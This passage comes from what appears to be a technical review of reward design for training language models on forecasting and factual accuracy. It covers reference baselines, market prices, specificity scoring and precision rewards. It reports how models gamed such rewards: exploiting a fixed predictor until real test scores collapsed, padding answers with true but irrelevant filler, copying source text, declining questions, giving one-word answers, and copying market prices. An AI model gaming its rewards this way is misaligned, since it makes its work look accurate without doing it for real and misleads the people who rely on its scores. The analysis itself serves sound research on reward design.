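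Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed a language model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief in a new hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as surprising if the test then moved that belief by at least 0.3. With a fixed prior, which did not take earlier findings into account, a run of 200 hypotheses produced about 85 surprises. Updating the prior with those findings removed 53.5% of the surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, for a net reduction of about 37.5%.

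Human experts found a smaller problem, as they judged that earlier findings would have been informative for 30% of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25% of 32 in social science.

A moving reference is supposed to fix this, as it does in a prediction market. But when the researchers replaced the fixed prior with the updated one in the search reward, the number of surprises that remained after updating hardly changed. The system still picked at random among the hypotheses the model proposed at each step. A better reward could guide it to a promising area but didn't stop it from testing redundant hypotheses there.

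The researchers then changed how the system picks hypotheses. It skipped those whose prior had moved by more than 0.2 after the model saw earlier findings, favoured those least similar to previous ones, and discarded near-duplicates. In runs of 500 hypotheses, this raised the number of remaining surprises by 31%, or about 41 per run. Discarding near-duplicates accounted for roughly half the gain. Some of the rest may come from using the same updated beliefs both to filter hypotheses and to count surprises.

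*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) counts a change in belief as progress only when the evidence warrants it. Its system also gives credit for narrowing down untested explanations. However, a language model judges how much each hypothesis would contribute, so this measure is harder to verify than a score based on outcomes.

### A test with known answers

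*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tests claims chosen by the model in a setting where every possible claim can be checked. Its main source is NAS-Bench-201, a table of results for 15,625 small neural networks. A typical claim is that changing one connection in a network helps more when another connection has a certain type. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true.

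A panel of other language models provided the reference by rating every claim without seeing the results. Yang and Shi adjusted these ratings to match how often such claims were true. They then scored a set of ten claims by its excess truth, which is the number of true claims minus the number expected from the panel's probabilities.

Yang and Shi tried to raise a chosen score by having Claude Opus repeatedly rewrite Claude Sonnet's instructions, rather than by training a model. When the score was the number of true claims, the panel's average rating of Sonnet's claims rose by 6.2 percentage points. Yang and Shi had predicted this and describe it as playing safe. The result comes from only one optimization run, but it shows the incentive to make easy claims.

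Another run rewarded true claims that the panel had rated below 50%. The resulting procedure drafts 30 claims, then keeps the ten that Sonnet rates as likely but predicts other models will rate as unlikely. The table compares this with other ways of choosing ten claims.

| How Sonnet's ten claims were chosen | True | Excess truth |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 79% | 1.10 |
| Draft 30, keep ten at random | 75% | 1.32 |
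| Draft 30, keep those Sonnet thinks most likely | 82% | 0.91 |
| Draft 30, keep those believed but expected to be doubted | 83% | 2.87 |
| Draft 30, keep those the panel rates least likely | 66% | 3.42 |
| Instructions optimized for a judge's ratings | 43% | 1.98 |

Choosing the most likely claims produced less excess truth than choosing at random, because the panel also expected those claims. Looking for doubted claims raised excess truth by 1.77 compared with writing ten claims directly, without making the claims less accurate. Selecting by the panel's ratings raised excess truth even more, but Sonnet never had access to those ratings.

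The improvement is less general than it looks, because it depends on about ten recurring claims and Yang and Shi confirmed it for only one model on one benchmark. About 40% of it came from making fewer false claims that the panel had expected to be true, rather than from finding unexpected truths. It is also unclear whether Sonnet followed the rule as written. When asked separately, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped.

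The last row shows a weakness of excess truth as a reward. In that run, the score was a language model's rating of novelty and quality, and the new instructions banned as too obvious the two kinds of claim that were most often true. Excess truth rose even though most of the claims were false, because the panel had expected even fewer to be true. A plain claim that the model believes with probability p has an expected excess truth of p − b, so a 25% claim with a reference of 5% has the same expected excess truth as a 95% claim with a reference of 75%. The improvement formula also rewards these two equally, but it requires the model to say "25%", which warns the reader that the claim is probably false. To address the problem, Yang and Shi counted an increase in excess truth as an improvement only if accuracy stayed at or above 80% of its original level.

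### Obvious claims with a wrong reference

The improvement formula can still reward an obvious claim if the reference is wrong about it. If a weak reference gives 0.7 to a claim that is 98% likely, the model earns 0.08 for it, nearly as much as for the 60% claim that others doubted. A model that can choose from millions of obvious claims only has to find the ones whose reference probabilities are badly wrong.

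Yang and Shi found such an error in their own first measure. They had asked the panel only for the probability that a change helps more under some condition, then subtracted that from 100% to get the probability that it helps less. But the remainder also included the chance of no consistent difference, which the panel usually considered most likely. The "helps less" claims therefore got references that were much too high, and true ones could almost never count as surprising.

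Letting Opus read experimental results before it proposed claims appeared to double its surprising true claims, from 1.08 to 2.12 per set. Nearly all of the gain came from Opus making more "helps more" claims. When Yang and Shi asked the panel about all three outcomes, the gain became a loss of 0.75. Three rounds of tests with criteria fixed in advance had missed the error, and Opus had not been trained to exploit it.

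Reddy M and Karmakar show how quickly selection can find errors like this. A language model wrote 32 solutions to each programming problem, trying only to solve it, and then rated them without running the code. The most overrated solution to each problem was rated too high by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code, with rewards determined by test results. A simple statistical model predicted those results. Fixed errors in this predictor create a similar incentive, although it is not a reference forecast. The table gives average scores at the end of training, from one run of each version.

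| Source of the reward | Predicted score | Actual test score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor fitted once | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Predictor refitted using a language model's ratings | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Predictor refitted using real test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Real test results every time | 0.46 | 0.46 |

When the predictor was fitted only once, the actual score first rose to 0.62 and then collapsed while the predicted score kept rising. Refitting used test results from only 10% of the model's recent answers, yet it prevented most of the damage. A reference forecast could be refitted in the same way on the claims a model has recently made. If the model kept exploiting a reference of 0.7 by making claims that were nearly always true, refitting would soon raise that reference towards 0.98.

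### Surprising claims that don't matter

Even with a perfect reference, a model can earn large rewards for useless facts. Suppose it looks up a stranger's phone number and claims that the last digit is 7. The reference is 0.1 and the model is certain, so the claim earns 0.81, nine times as much as the 60% claim. The claim is true and technically informative, but hardly anyone would want to know the digit.

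The human ratings of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses suggest that surprise and importance are different. Searching for surprise produced far more discoveries that people found surprising, but their average ratings were 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness. Searches guided by a language model's opinion of what was surprising, interesting or useful got similar ratings, between 0.73 and 0.76 for interest and between 0.78 and 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. We would also expect these figures if rewarding surprise did nothing to select important hypotheses.

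A designer can multiply the improvement on each claim by a weight w for its importance. The expected reward becomes w(p − b)², and the model still does best by reporting its honest probability as long as w doesn't depend on that probability or on the outcome. If w is 0 for phone numbers and 10 for drug interactions, the model gets no reward for looking up phone numbers. The weights are safest when they come from a decision someone faces, such as which of several drugs to test next. If a language model assigned the weights after reading each claim, the model in training could learn to make trivial claims sound important.

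## Which baseline should an answer have to beat?

When a model is rewarded for improving on a reference forecast, the choice of reference matters most to training if the model picks its own claims, because the reference then determines which claims are worth making. If the question is fixed, the choice has little effect on training, because subtracting a reference score leaves the best answer unchanged. *Beyond Brier* points out that the choice also doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions. It does determine how much of a published skill score is credit for things people already knew.

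### The candidates

Meteorologists usually compare a forecast with chance, climatology or persistence, which repeats the latest observation (JWGFVR lists all three). Xu and colleagues report that forecasts of news events are usually compared with those of human forecasters and prediction markets. The table lists the main options for language models.

| Baseline | What a forecaster must know to match it | What then earns credit |
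|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | Nothing | Knowing that some events are rare |
| Overall base rate | How often events in the whole set happen | Knowing which kinds of event are common |
| Base rate of the category | How often events of this kind happen | Knowing how this case differs from others of its kind |
| A model's forecast from the question alone | General knowledge and the wording of the question | Finding and using new evidence |
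| An earlier model's forecast | Whatever that model could work out | Anything the new model does better, including calibration |
| Crowd forecast or market price | Roughly what is publicly known | Information or judgement that the crowd lacks |

ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly asks models about future events, included a question in September 2025 on whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. Record holders usually keep their records for another month, so a forecast of 98% shows no special insight. It would score much better than a constant forecast of 0.5, but no better than a persistence baseline, which assumes that she keeps the record.

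The same forecasts can have very different skill depending on the baseline. The version of Ibis0 that answers biology questions immediately had a Brier score of 0.193. Its skill is 23% against a constant forecast of 0.5, which is also the base rate in every domain of that test. Its skill is 42% against the same model before training, which scored 0.334. Recalibrating the untrained model lowers that model's score to 0.232 and reduces the skill to 17%. An earlier model is therefore a fairer baseline if the designer recalibrates it first.

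### How mixing groups creates skill

Suppose a test contains two equal-sized groups of events. In one group 90% of the events happen, and in the other 10% do. A forecaster who knows only each event's group forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 and gets a Brier score of 0.09. Always forecasting the overall base rate of 0.5 gets 0.25. The forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 64%, despite knowing nothing about individual events beyond their group. AUROC is misleading in the same way, at 0.90 for the whole test but 0.50 within each group.

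As in the earlier example of the wet city and the dry city, the 64% reflects real information only if nobody already knew which group each event belonged to.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary planet with two small islands. The forecasts for each island are random draws from its climate, so they contain no information beyond that climate. The event being forecast is a temperature above a fixed threshold. As Hamill and Juras moved the islands' average temperatures apart, the measured skill rose from zero towards one, although the forecasts became no more useful to anyone on either island.

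They found the same effect in real forecasts of January and February rain across the United States from 1979 to 2003. When they pooled the whole country, the forecasts scored about 0.415 on Gilbert's scale, where Finley got 0.216. When they instead sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rained, scored each group separately and averaged the results, the score fell to about 0.28.

The simplest remedy is to use each group's own base rate as its reference. In the example with two groups, the reference then scores 0.09, the same as the forecaster, so the skill is zero. Another option is to calculate the skill in each group and average the results. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a forecaster has 40% skill on events with a base rate of 50% and none on equally many events with a base rate of 2%. The average of the two skills is 20%. But if we average the Brier scores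 before calculating skill, the skill is 37%, because nearly all of the reference's error comes from the events with a 50% base rate.

Hamill and Juras also suggest choosing events that are equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. The biology benchmark used for Ibis0 is similarly balanced, with half of the hypotheses true in each domain.

Smaller groups make the baseline more specific but harder to estimate. If the true rate is 30% and the designer estimates it from 20 past cases, the baseline has an expected Brier score of 0.2205 instead of 0.21. A forecaster who knows only the true rate then appears to have about 5% skill. If the designer instead takes the rate from the 20 cases in the test itself, the baseline overfits those cases, and the same forecaster appears to have about −5% skill.

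Sets of forecasting questions usually mix topics such as elections, sports results, share prices and wars. The skill scores of 15% to 19% for the five versions of GPT-OSS-120B used a single base rate of 28.5% for all questions. If half of those questions were of a kind that resolves to "yes" 10% of the time, and the other half of a kind that resolves to "yes" 47% of the time, a forecaster who knew only these two rates would have a skill score of 17%. The models' forecasts may well reflect more than such differences in base rates, but a comparison with one overall rate can't show whether they do.

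### Forecasting from the question alone

A language model can infer from a question's wording what kind of event it describes. The model's forecast from the question alone therefore works as a base rate for a very narrow category, adjusted for other information the model learned in training. With this forecast as the baseline, a designer doesn't need to keep dividing questions into narrower categories.

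Ye and colleagues measured how much evidence adds to such a forecast. They tested forecasts on 230 events on the prediction market Polymarket between March and May 2026, made on several dates for each event. They saved the news articles that their trained model, AlphaBet, had found and gave them to four models that could not search for more. The same models also forecast from the question alone.

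Most of the questions had more than two outcomes, so the Brier scores below sum the squared errors for all outcomes and range from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

| Model | Question alone | With AlphaBet's articles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.612 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.638 | 0.125 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.801 | 0.686 | 0.115 |
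| AlphaBet (GLM-4.5-Air after training) | 0.765 | 0.628 | 0.137 |

Without articles, AlphaBet did barely better than assigning equal probabilities. Nearly all of its skill on these questions therefore came from the articles, which lowered its score by 0.137, or 18% (lower is better).

GPT-5.6 Terra had the best score in both columns but the smallest gain, partly because its forecasts from the question alone were already good. Its training data run to February 2026, so they include news from after GLM-4.5-Air's release in July 2025. If each model were scored on its improvement over its own forecast from the question alone, the best forecaster would come last, so a fair comparison needs the same baseline for every model.

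Given the same articles, training improved AlphaBet's Brier score by 0.058. The column without articles shows that training also improved the score by 0.035 when the model had none. More than half of the improvement with articles could therefore come from better general forecasting habits, such as making less extreme forecasts. The rest suggests that the model learned to use the articles better.

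Ye and colleagues also used the log score to compare the forecasts with Polymarket's on the same dates. Every model they tested did worse than the market, including AlphaBet, which had gained a great deal from reading the news. On a geometric average, the probability AlphaBet assigned to the actual outcome was about 67% of the market's. Before training it was 48%, the same as if the model had assigned equal probabilities to all outcomes.

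### Metaculus: chance and other forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus uses two scores with very different baselines. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% gets 0, and certainty in the right outcome gets 100. The score is proper, but it gives credit for easy questions. An honest forecast of 98% earns 86 points on average, and an honest forecast of 60% earns only 3.

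The peer score replaces chance with the other people who answered the question:

100 × (ln p − average of ln pⱼ)

Here the pⱼ are the probabilities the others gave to the actual outcome. If everyone says 98%, everyone gets zero. Subtracting the others' scores keeps the score proper.

But the peer score is a weak test of new information, because it compares a forecaster with the average score of the others rather than the score of their average forecast. Suppose two people say 90% and 50%, and a third copies their average, 70%. The third earns about 4 points if the event happens and 29 if it doesn't. Copying the average never loses points, because the log score of an average forecast is never lower than the average of the individual log scores. To make copying earn nothing, a designer can combine the crowd's forecasts first and use the combined forecast's score as the baseline.

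Metaculus does this when it compares teams of bots with teams of professional forecasters. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and calculates a peer score with the other team as the only opponent. Wilson (2026) gives the record so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
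| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead over the bots was comparable to giving the actual outcome a probability of 73% when the bots gave it 60%. By summer 2026, the lead had shrunk to the equivalent of 60.2% against 60%, a statistical tie (p = 0.94). However, this comparison uses only the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals still individually finished ahead of every bot.

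### ForecastBench: adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench has a harder problem, because its forecasters answer different questions. A model that joined in 2026 has never answered the questions that people answered in 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that they therefore subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty, d, from the squared error:

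adjusted score = average of (p − y)² − d

Suppose one forecaster has a squared error of 0.04 on a question with difficulty 0.02, and another has 0.15 on a question with difficulty 0.20. The first has the lower error, but subtracting each question's difficulty gives 0.02 for the first and −0.05 for the second, so the second does better after the adjustment.

Half of the questions come from prediction platforms. For these, d is the squared error of the market price, so the adjusted score is the negative of the reward for improving on that price. The other half come from data series such as inflation rates, which have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a model in which each squared error is the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. A question counts as difficult if forecasters did worse on it than they usually do.

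ForecastBench then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, gives the formula for market questions:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C, the average difficulty of all the market questions, was 0.077 in August 2026. The benchmark's human reference is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. On 57 market questions they had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Their adjusted score is −0.017 and their index is 75.6.

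The index is meant for interpreting scores, not for training. For a single question, without the adjustment, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − y|), so it rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds called it strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then acknowledged the error after a reader pointed it out. The error did not affect ForecastBench's rankings, because ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root.

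The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, but their market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because C had risen by more than a third. The adjusted score stayed at −0.017, so it is better for comparisons over time.

Subtracting the market's error doesn't remove every effect of difficulty. Dominus found that when the market's squared error is 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 higher, so forecasters look better against the market on questions where the market does badly. This made little difference to the superforecasters' result, but it could matter for a model that chose which questions to answer.

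In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first on the leaderboard. The system searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Cassi's system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions in August, Cassi's system had an index of 76.6, one point above the superforecasters' index.

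Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself says that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The adjustment assumes that beating the market by 0.017 was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. Only a new round on shared questions can test that assumption.

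### The case for the market price

Anyone who knows something that a market price doesn't reflect can profit by trading on it. Prices therefore tend to include base rates, recent news and the obvious implications of a question's wording. An honest claim earns (p − b)² over a price of b, so a model gets no credit for repeating what the price already includes.

Using the market price as the baseline removes the credit for copying it, which would be large on ForecastBench. Half of the market questions there have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1, so a forecaster can do well on them by agreeing with everyone else. Copying the price given in the prompt gets a Brier score of 0.084, which is a skill of 66% against a constant 0.5 but zero against the price itself.

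Few forecasters beat the market price. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. 442 sets were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market. This is reasonable evidence for these two because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

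The comparison was slightly harsh because the price in the prompts was ten days older than the one used for scoring. But 75% of the leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

### Problems with the market price

A market with few traders can have an inaccurate price. One person may have set it weeks ago, or the profit from correcting it may have been too small to attract anyone. On Manifold, one of ForecastBench's sources, people trade with play money. If a price is off by ten percentage points, correcting it improves the Brier score by 0.01 on average, which is more than half of the superforecasters' lead over the market. A model that chooses its claims could seek out such errors. A designer can reduce this risk by using only markets with enough trading.

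The baseline price also has to be as recent as the model's information. On the ForecastBench questions with two prices ten days apart, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older one. If the older price were the baseline, a model could earn a skill of 9% by copying the newer one. If the baseline were newer than the model's information, the model would lose reward for not knowing the latest news.

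A model can also copy the price if it appears in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is an honest answer for a model that has nothing to add, but it looks like excellent forecasting when judged by raw Brier score. The models ForecastBench ran itself had a typical index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, where always answering 0.5 scores 50.

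Copying the price would have given the models 70.9, so departing from it made their results worse overall. A reward based on outcomes would teach such models to copy the price more closely, making it their safe answer in place of the base rate, at least until they learned to recognize when a price was wrong.

Leaving the price out of the prompt keeps a model from copying it directly, but a model that searches the web may find it anyway. Bastani and colleagues expect this to become more common as models become more capable. AlphaBet's archive of news articles makes prices harder to find, although articles sometimes quote them.

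Even a perfect price leaves little to learn from. Suppose the price is 0.60 and the model's evidence supports 0.65. The expected gain is 0.05², or 0.0025 Brier points. The number of independent questions before such a gain equals its standard error is

4p(1 − p)/(p − b)²

which is 364 here. Against a constant 0.5, the same forecast gains 0.0225 and needs only about 40 questions. But most of that larger gain is credit for what the market already knew. If the prompt includes the price, the model can reach 0.60 by copying. Only the last 0.0025 rewards its own evidence, whatever baseline the designer subtracts.

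This suggests training a model on fixed questions without showing it the market price, so that it has to find and weigh evidence itself, and using the price to judge what it has learned. For claims that the model chooses, the price is a good baseline if the market is active and the dates match. Most claims have no market, so a designer could instead use the forecast of a separate, frozen model with access to the same public information, recalibrated within each category of claim.

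A designer can test any baseline before training by scoring forecasters who add no information. Hamill and Juras recommend checking that climatology gets a skill of zero, and Dominus recommends publishing the score for copying the price. If either strategy earns a positive reward, a model can earn it the same way.

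## What happens when the model decides how much to say, or whether to answer?

A model asked when Barack Obama was born could correctly answer "August 4, 1961", "1961" or "the twentieth century". If a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, a model that isn't sure of the date does best by naming the century, because that answer is most likely to be right. The RLCR reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* has the same weakness. A model can also avoid errors by not answering.

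### Grading answers by how specific they are

One remedy is to pay less for vaguer answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, list the correct answers to each question from the most specific to the least. An answer that matches level i on the list scores

e^(−λ(i − 1))

and an answer that matches nothing scores 0. The designer chooses λ, which sets how quickly the score falls.

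Suppose a correct birth date scores 1, the year alone scores 0.5, the decade 0.25 and the century 0.125. If a model estimates that it has a 10% chance of getting the date right, 60% for the year, 95% for the decade and 99.9% for the century, its expected scores are 0.10, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.12, so it should name the year. In general, moving to the next less specific answer raises the expected score only if it more than doubles the chance of being right.

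The weakness of this score is that it counts levels, which can differ in how much information they carry. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom or what the question is about, such as "Earth" for where an actress was born. They had a language model write the vaguer answers for about 12,000 questions, then checked a sample by hand and found that 6% of the answers were trivial. One accepted answer to the question of which music label represents a certain singer was "a music label". Under the halving rule, a model would get half the full score for that answer, which only repeats the question.

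### Buying accuracy with vagueness

The same work includes a method for choosing the level of detail. The model answers a question several times, and a language model then states what the answers have in common. Three guesses at an economist's birthday, all on different days in 1958, become "1958", which is correct. If the answers share nothing meaningful, the output is "I don't know". When Yona and colleagues accepted correct answers at any level of detail, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The gain came from removing unreliable details from otherwise correct answers, without adding new knowledge to the model.

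Other methods come with a statistical guarantee, for example that at least 90% of answers will contain no false claims. Conformal prediction, a general technique for setting thresholds, can provide one. The designer takes 99 earlier answers and gives every claim in them a confidence score. For each answer, the designer finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim if all claims scoring below it were deleted. The designer then applies the 90th lowest of these 99 thresholds to new answers. If the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, the claims left in an answer will all be true at least 90% of the time.

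The guarantee against false claims holds even if the confidence scores are worthless, but the threshold must then be so high that it removes most of the answer. An empty answer also meets the guarantee, since it contains no false claims. Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one instead of deleting it keeps more of the content, but the guarantee still covers only errors. A comparison of two such methods therefore needs to include how much of the answer each one keeps.

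### Rewarding the accuracy of long answers

Long answers make the problem harder because they contain many claims. The usual measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a checker finds supported by evidence. An answer with a single true claim has the same perfect precision as one with fifty claims that are all true.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this measure to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. An automatic checker extracts the T claims in an answer and counts the F claims that web search results support. The reward has up to three parts:

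F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part of the reward is precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and helpful. The model was trained with different weights for these parts and tested on six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compares the trained model's answers with the original model's.

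| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weighted ten times as much | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

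Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original answers. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail, yet GPT-4o preferred the model's answers even less often. The extra claims were mostly true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

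The formula explains why this raises the reward. Suppose 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, giving a reward of 30/41, or 0.73. Adding a claim that has probability q of being supported makes the expected reward (30 + q)/42, which is higher only if q is above 0.73. In general, another claim raises the expected reward if its probability of passing the check is above F/(T + 1). A general truth about immigration law always meets that standard, but a claim about Wildes that is 60% likely to be right does not meet it here, even if it is exactly what the user wanted to know. The incentive to choose easy predictions therefore also applies within a single answer.

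The formula also explains why rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers shorter. Because of the 1 in the denominator, one true claim scores only 0.5, while fifty score 0.98. At its lower weight, the detail term barely changes the standard for a new claim, moving it from 0.73 to 0.72 in the example, so some of the difference between the first two rewards may be chance.

The relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. However, the term rewards almost the same thing that the win rate measures, because in both cases a language model compares the answer with the original model's. Chen and colleagues used a weaker judge for training than for testing, which reduces the risk that the model learned one judge's quirks, but no people rated the answers.

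### Filler claims and one-word answers

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including this one. The researchers applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B and tested them in the same way. None substantially improved on the model without factuality training.

They call a claim filler if evidence supports it but it doesn't address the question. For each method that wrote long answers, about two-fifths of the biographies contained filler. Counting only relevant claims as correct lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests. Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of filler claims, even with the relevance term included.

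This confirms that the reward favors filler, but not that training produced it. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the untrained model's biographies lost 6.8 points, while those of the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward lost only 4.1. On general requests, the trained model lost more than the untrained one, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The reproduction also used only a tenth of the original training, and the reward hardly changed during it, so it is weak evidence of what the full method would do. The estimates of filler are probably too high as well. A language model chose which claims to remove as irrelevant, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with only 55% of the removals.

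One of the other methods, FAITH, failed in the opposite direction. Its training examples and reward come from short factual questions, and the reward accepts any answer that forms part of the reference answer. When Amatya and colleagues asked the trained model for biographies, it replied with a word or a short phrase. Its answers averaged 0.6 claims, of which 0.4 were supported, while the untrained model's averaged 27.6, of which 12.0 were supported. Yet the trained model's precision was the highest of all, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model.

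On general requests, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claims. Its precision on these requests is 10% if answers without claims count as zero and 78% if they are excluded. Excluding them from the reward would encourage the model to avoid making checkable claims.

### Discounting claims that add nothing

Several methods try to recognize empty claims and withhold credit for them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early one, Core, a filter for measures of factual precision. They showed that models can score above 80% on such measures by repeating obvious facts in different words, for example that a football player plays football and belongs to a squad.

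Core starts with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". It weights each claim by its surprisal,

−ln P(claim | the obvious statements)

which is close to zero for a claim that follows from the list and large for one that few people would have guessed. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to the condition that no selected claim implies another. Only the selected claims count towards precision, so ten versions of the same fact count once.

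Surprisal is a better measure of specificity than the number of levels. Suppose someone is equally likely to have been born on any day in a known century. The century has a surprisal of zero, the year ln 100, or 4.6, and the exact date about 10.5. Suppose also that a correct answer scores its surprisal and a wrong one scores zero. If a model can give the right year but can only guess the day, its guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and an expected score of 0.03. The year alone scores 4.6, which is more than either the guessed date or the century. As a training reward, though, surprisal would still need a penalty for errors, because calling a coin toss at random would otherwise score 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35, on average.

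Core's filter came from work on evaluation. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, use a related test in training. Their models answer questions from retrieved passages, and the usual reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B with this reward, then tried two common defences against gaming it, a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour and a penalty for copying.

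| Reward | Supported sentences | Words copied from the passages | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Questions declined | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Supported sentences | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| With a penalty for moving away | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

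A copied sentence is nearly always supported, so the model learned to copy a few words and stop. When copying was penalized, it wrote empty sentences and declined most questions. Every version scored higher on support than the original model but gave fewer of the expected answers.

A sentence is vacuous if the checker would accept it given only the question. If the question is about a song, "the song was released" needs no evidence from the passages. Pham and colleagues run the checker twice on each sentence, once with the passages and once with only the question. The sentence earns credit if the passages support it, the question doesn't, and the model didn't copy it.

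Group-relative training normally gives every sentence in an answer the same training signal, so an empty sentence in a good answer becomes more likely. The method instead compares each sentence with every sentence in all the sampled answers to the same question. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence gets the minimum reward, so training never reinforces it.

Across four models and five sets of questions, this reward cut the error rate of the sentences that models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Two language models that compared whole answers rated those from models trained with this reward about equal to the original model's, and rated none of the other trained models above the original. The reward is designed so that it never favors declining to answer, so it can't teach a model when to say "I don't know".

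Neither surprisal nor the vacuity test would have prevented the answer about Leon Wildes. The details of immigration law don't follow from his existence or from the question, so they would count as informative under both tests. Deciding whether a claim is needed requires some account of what a good answer should contain.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics, which list the points an answer should cover. A common training reward is the share of those points covered. This reward has the opposite fault to precision, because adding a paragraph can raise the score but never lower it. In a test on medical questions, a model trained with this reward covered more points, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

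FORK gives each point on the list one unit of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address that point. A sentence that gives the correct dose of a drug gets the full unit if it is the only one to do so, but only a quarter if four sentences give the dose. A sentence about the drug's history gets nothing unless that history is on the list. A language model sets how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary, and FORK defines precision as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

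The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the share of points covered. With equal weights and a list of ten points, three answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Points covered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sentences, both necessary and correct, covering 2 points | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 10 sentences, 8 necessary and correct, covering 8 points | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
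| 30 sentences, 9 necessary and correct, covering 9 points | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

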